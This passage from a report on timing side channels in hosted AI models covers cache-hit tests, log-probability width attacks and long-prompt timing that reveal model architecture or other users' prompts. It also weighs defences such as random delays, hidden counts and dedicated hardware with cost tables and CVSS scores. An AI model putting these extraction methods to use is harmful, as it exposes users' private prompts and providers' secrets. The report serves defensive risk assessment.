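**n ≈ 2 × (σ / Δ)² × 6.2**

Here Δ is the average time a hit saves and σ is the standard deviation of the response times. The 6.2 comes from (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 sets the detection rate.

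If a cache hit saves 50 milliseconds and the noise is 100 milliseconds, the tester needs about 50 measurements per group. With 300 milliseconds of noise, the tester needs about 445. Using Gu and colleagues' much stricter false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁸, the tester would need about 330 measurements per group at the lower noise level and 3,000 at the higher. At either false-alarm rate, tripling the noise requires nine times as many measurements.

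Adding noise slows responses for every customer. To raise the total noise from 100 to 300 milliseconds, the provider has to add a random delay with a standard deviation of √(300² − 100²) ≈ 283 milliseconds. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, a common choice, its average is also 283 milliseconds, so each request takes that much longer on average.

The tester pays very little extra by comparison. Taking 50 measurements per group costs about 14 cents and taking 445 costs about $1.20, with 5,000-token prompts, 25 priming requests for each intended hit and text-embedding-3-small's price of $0.02 per million tokens.

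Random delay protects prompts better than it protects architecture. An attacker trying to steal a prompt gets only one clean measurement per guess, but one testing the architecture can use a new random prompt each time and keep measuring for weeks, since the architecture doesn't change.

Delays have to be long even against a thief. In *Where the Savings Go*, random noise of 20 milliseconds left the attacker's advantage above 0.98. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, 9 to 16 times the difference they were meant to hide. Chu and colleagues rejected both random delay and fixed padding because delays large enough to work would remove most of the speed gained from caching.

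### Hiding or rounding usage counts

If a service returns no cached-token count, the changed-ending test needs hundreds of timed requests instead of two. Omitting the count might be enough to prevent the test on a service like DeepSeek, whose cache hits didn't show in the 2024 audit's timings.

Rounding the reported cached-token count removes much less information. OpenAI's rounding on older models makes it harder to recover a prompt one token at a time, because most added tokens leave the count unchanged, but a cache hit on several thousand tokens is still obvious.

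Hiding the count also conflicts with charging less for cached tokens. Customers need the count to check their bills, and a tester can calculate the count from the bill. Reporting only a monthly total wouldn't prevent this, since the tester could use a separate account for the experiment. A provider that wants to hide hits completely has to charge the same for hits and misses.

### Limiting log probabilities

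If a service returns no log probabilities, testers cannot compute the width by the published methods. The restrictions that OpenAI and Google introduced in 2024 only made the attack more expensive, but removing the values altogether stops both that attack and the first phase of NightVision. Removing them takes the provider almost no computing time, but customers can no longer use them to judge how confident a model is or to check whether it has changed.

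This measure also weakens the timing attack on depth, because NightVision's formula gives only the product of depth and width. If the product is 131,072, the model could have 16 layers of width 8,192, 32 of width 4,096 or 64 of width 2,048. With the proportions of Llama 3.1 8B, those layers would contain about 14, 7 or 3.5 billion weights respectively. Testers could still guess the width from published models, so the defence makes the estimate less certain but doesn't prevent it.

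### Partitioned and dedicated machines

Partitioning a GPU blocks Prime+Probe by giving each customer a separate part of the GPU's cache. Nvidia's partitions still leak the timing of a model's operations, however. A dedicated machine has no other tenants who could mount an attack from the same hardware. Neither defence affects what a customer can measure remotely.

The cost of dedicated hardware depends mainly on the size of the model. A provider whose model already fills several GPUs loses little by reserving them. A small company whose model fits into one of a GPU's seven partitions might pay up to seven times as much for the whole chip, if the price is proportional to the share. Dedicated hardware doesn't help when the model runs on the customer's own servers or phone.

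### Flattening the long-prompt curve

None of these measures removes the bend in response times for long prompts. Making every response take equally long would be the most direct way to hide it, but Claude Sonnet 5 needs about 12 seconds for a 900,000-token prompt, and customers who ask short questions would not accept that wait.

A cheaper option is to add just enough delay to turn the curve into a straight line. Epoch AI's curve for GPT-5.6 Terra has a squared term of 8.03x², where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. For prompts of up to 900,000 tokens, the delay needed at each length is:

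**extra wait = 8.03 × x × (0.9 − x) seconds**

The added delay would be 0.07 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt and would reach its maximum of 1.6 seconds at 450,000 tokens. Response times would then rise by a steady 12.8 seconds per million tokens, close to the 13.1 that Epoch AI measured for Sonnet 5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic pads its responses this way, but delays this small would be enough to hide the difference between the two curves.

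In practice, the provider would need a larger margin, because prefill takes longer when the service is busy and the provider can only delay responses. If the line allowed only for normal load, the bend would reappear at the busiest times of day.

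## How a provider decides how much leakage to accept

A provider doesn't have to stop every leak about its own architecture. Gu and colleagues write that when a leak exposes only the provider's own intellectual property, "it is up to the provider to determine their level of risk ...". They don't say how to set that level, but general risk-management standards offer a method.

### What risk tolerance means

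The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives" in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST doesn't prescribe a level of tolerance. It expects tolerance to differ between uses and change over time, and it warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources.

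NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes risk tolerance from risk appetite, which is the broad amount and type of risk senior leaders are willing to take. In its example, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day. The tolerance is that email must not fail for more than five minutes during core hours, which is specific enough to check.

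A provider could write similar statements about architecture. Its appetite might allow customers to learn general facts about a model but not its exact dimensions. Its tolerance might be that no outsider can estimate the width to within 10% for less than $100,000. The logit-bias attack of 2024, which found the exact width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model for $800, was far outside that limit. NightVision would probably be within it, since it would cost roughly $1.3 million and its estimates were off by 23% on average in tests on open models.

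NIST is revising the AI framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, none of which affects the definition of tolerance. In a newer, more relevant draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues advise organisations to re-evaluate their tolerance for AI risks often, because attacks and defences keep changing. According to the project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the agency is still reviewing comments on the draft.

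### Why users' data is different

A provider bears the loss when it accepts a leak about its architecture, but the loss from leaked prompts falls on its users, who may not know that the provider accepted the leak.

Contracts and privacy law limit the provider's choice. Megas and colleagues include both among the obligations an organisation must understand and manage. A provider that has promised customers separate caches can't merge them just because sharing would save more than the expected damages. Prompts can also contain personal data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle such data to protect it in proportion to the risk to the people concerned.

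Cache sharing within a customer's organisation is a partial exception, because the customer can decide how much leakage to accept, but only if the provider discloses how the cache is shared. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive whose prompts contain sensitive business data that other employees shouldn't see. The customer decides who belongs to the organisation and can create separate ones for different groups. Gu and colleagues didn't count this kind of sharing as a vulnerability because OpenAI and Anthropic documented it.

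### The decision in order

For a leak that exposes only the architecture, a provider can work through seven steps:

1. **Say what is secret and how its loss would cause harm.** NIST considers "I'm worried about floods" too vague to analyse and recommends describing a cause and its effect. For a cache leak, this might be: "A competitor could time prompts with a shared prefix, learn that our embedding model is decoder-only, and catch up with us six months sooner."
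2. **Subtract what is public or easy to guess.** The provider should check its own papers and ask what a well-informed competitor already believes. Measured in bits, a test that confirms a near-certainty reveals almost nothing.
3. **Ask what an observer would do with the answer.** A fact that changes no competitor's plans causes little loss, even if nobody outside the company knew it.
4. **Estimate the cost and error of getting it.** The provider knows the true architecture, so it can run the published attacks on its own service and measure exactly how wrong they are.
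5. **Price the defences.** The price includes slower responses and lost customers as well as computing time. A defence also has to cover every platform that offers the model. The 2024 audit detected caching for text-embedding-3-small on Microsoft's Azure as well as at OpenAI, so a change at OpenAI alone would have left the test available.
6. **Choose a response and decide who signs off the remaining risk.** NIST lists four responses: accept, transfer, mitigate and avoid. Switching caching off avoids the changed-ending test, and delaying hits mitigates it. Insurance might transfer some of the financial loss, but it can't make a published fact secret again. Whatever risk remains needs an accountable owner. Engineers see what caching saves and researchers know what is secret, so the owner should be an executive who answers for both.
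7. **Write down what would reopen the decision.** Examples are a cheaper attack, an unusual new design or a large change in how much text customers reuse. NightVision would have been such a trigger for a provider that had relied on removing logit bias.

### Two hypothetical cases

The loss from leakage and the cost of a defence are easier to compare in the same units. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft that encourages organisations to describe technology risks in financial and other terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks. NIST calculates exposure by multiplying the probability of an event by the total loss it would cause.

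For an architecture leak, the relevant figure is the part of the exposure that a defence would remove:

**loss prevented = L × a × q × (1 − r)**

*L* is the loss if a competitor learns the fact and acts on it, *a* is the probability that the competitor would change its plans after learning it had been wrong about the fact, *q* is the probability that it was wrong to begin with, and *r* is the probability that it would learn the fact another way even with the defence in place.

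A provider might offer an embedding model whose type it has never disclosed and a chat model that everyone assumes is decoder-only. All figures in this example are hypothetical and cover one year. The defence is to switch caching off.

| | Embedding model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing all prompts without a cache | $2 million | $100 million |
| Share of that cost that caching saves | 5% | 70% |
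| **Value of caching** | **$100,000** | **$70 million** |
| Loss if a competitor acts on the answer (L) | $1 million | $10 million |
| Chance that it would change its plans (a) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it was wrong beforehand (q) | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that it finds out another way (r) | 40% | 40% |
| **Loss prevented by switching caching off** | **$60,000** | **$12,000** |

The provider should keep caching for both models, but the embedding model is a close call. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

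| Change for the embedding model | Loss prevented | Value of caching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $100,000 | Keep caching |
| The loss is $2 million | $120,000 | $100,000 | Switch it off |
| Caching saves only 2% of the cost | $60,000 | $40,000 | Switch it off |
| The competitor was already 85% sure | $18,000 | $100,000 | Keep caching |

The provider can measure how much caching saves, but it largely has to guess how much the leakage would cost. Few people could say with confidence whether a competitor's knowledge of the model's type would cost $1 million or $2 million, so the provider can't decide this case by comparing the two amounts.

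Delaying hits is probably better for the embedding model. Customers often compute embeddings in bulk to build a search index, where a fraction of a second per request matters little. The provider would keep most of the $100,000 saving and prevent most of the $60,000 loss. It would also need to remove the small numerical differences between hits and misses that Gu and colleagues found in OpenAI's embeddings.

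For the chat model, caching is worth about 5,800 times as much as the loss that switching it off would prevent. Even if competitors had no idea of the model's type and were wrong half the time, switching caching off would prevent a loss of only $600,000. Giving up caching would be worthwhile only if the potential loss were at least about $1.2 billion.

A loss that large is conceivable only if the chat model has an unusual and valuable design, such as a new kind of attention. But a competitor might then detect the design by timing long prompts, which works without caching. If this raised r to 90%, the potential loss would have to reach $7 billion. Switching caching off may therefore do little to protect the most valuable secret.

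### What providers accept in practice

AI companies don't publish how much architecture leakage they will accept, but their actions give some indication. At least five providers changed their caching or its documentation after the 2024 audit, and OpenAI stopped global sharing for text-embedding-3-small before Gu and colleagues published their results. These changes protected and informed users, but didn't rule out a test of the architecture that needs only a customer's own cache entries.

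OpenAI and Anthropic still offered caching in late 2026 and published detailed rules for using it. OpenAI turns it on by default for supported models and provides a tool that diagnoses cache misses. Anthropic has a similar tool that compares consecutive requests and reports where the prompts diverged. These tools help ordinary customers save money, but they could also help someone run the changed-ending test.

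OpenAI warns developers only about users probing each other's cache entries. Its remedy is a separate cache key for each user, which still lets users hit their own entries.

OpenAI's examples also show how much customers would lose without caching. In one deployment, which graded conversations against a fixed set of instructions, about 70% of input tokens came from the cache. In another, an agent that kept adding to long conversations, the figure was above 90%. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, so the first customer pays about 37% of the uncached input price. The second pays about 22% if 90% of its tokens are cached and it writes the rest to the cache at 1.25 times the normal price. Without caching, their input bills would be about 2.7 and 4.7 times as high.

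OpenAI and Google acted against the logit-bias attack, which revealed models' exact widths and some of their weights. They could do so by restricting a combination of settings. The changed-ending test reveals one coarse fact, and preventing it would mean giving up or disguising a feature that many customers rely on.

This contrast suggests that the companies tolerate the coarse leak more readily, but it doesn't show why. They may have weighed the tradeoffs or considered the architecture obvious. They may also feel unable to drop caching while competitors offer it, or they may never have discussed the question.

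### Severity scores and security levels

The nearest public rating is for vLLM's prefix-cache timing leak, CVE-2025-46570. MITRE's official record, *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), lists its severity as 2.6 out of 10 (low). According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the leak affects versions before 0.9.0.

The score covers the leakage of prompts rather than architecture. The advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, describes an attacker who shares a server with the victim and tries to guess a sensitive prompt or a valuable system prompt.

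The score comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which assigns a number to each property of an attack. For this one, the calculation is:

**impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41**

**exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18**

**score = 1.41 + 1.18 = 2.59, rounded up to 2.6**

The 0.22 stands for a low loss of confidentiality. In the second line, 0.85 means that the attack works over a network, 0.44 that it is complex, and the first 0.62 that the attacker needs an ordinary account. The second 0.62 means that another person has to do something, presumably that the victim has to send a prompt.

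The same formula gives the architecture test a higher score. No victim has to act, so the last 0.62 becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 3.1. If the service also returns cached-token counts, the test is no longer complex, so the 0.44 becomes 0.77 and the score reaches 4.3, in the "medium" band. The basic score measures how easy an attack is and how much confidentiality the system loses, but not what the information is worth or who suffers, so a higher score doesn't mean that the architecture leak does more harm than prompt theft.

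In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed another well-known scale, this one for the theft of weights. Its five security levels rank AI developers by how capable an attacker their defences can withstand, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. A thief with the weights and the matching software can run the model, so the potential loss is far greater than from leaking a few facts about its architecture. The levels therefore offer little guidance on how much to spend on hiding a model's depth. They are more relevant to the logit-bias attack, because it recovered part of the weights.

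### When small leaks add up

A provider that judges each leak separately may underestimate their combined effect. NightVision, for example, needs an estimate of the model's width to work out its depth from response times. Log probabilities that reveal the width therefore also help a competitor find the depth, and a provider that considers only the value of the width will protect them too little.

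A provider that judges defences one at a time can also reject defences that are worthwhile together. Suppose a competitor could learn a valuable fact from either cache hits or long-prompt timings, the expected loss is $100 million, and blocking either route costs $20 million. Blocking one route prevents nothing if the competitor uses the other, so each defence looks like a waste of money on its own. Blocking both would cost $40 million and prevent the whole loss.

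NIST recommends considering combinations of risks. If an organisation lists a website outage and a help-desk outage as separate risks, it may need a third entry for both happening at once. NIST also names overconfidence as a common bias, such as when people make unreasonably low estimates of how likely an attack is.

A provider can test its judgement of how much a model leaks by asking a few employees who don't know the architecture to work it out, with a fixed budget and only a customer's access. They would combine every signal they could find, and the provider would compare their answer with the real design. If they came close, the provider would have underestimated the combined leak. A wrong answer would be less conclusive, because outsiders might have more time or find a better method.

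Despite this objection, a provider need not block every leak. Some signals reveal the same information, so adding up their separate values can also overstate the loss. Blocking every leak may cost more than the secret is worth, especially if the design is conventional.
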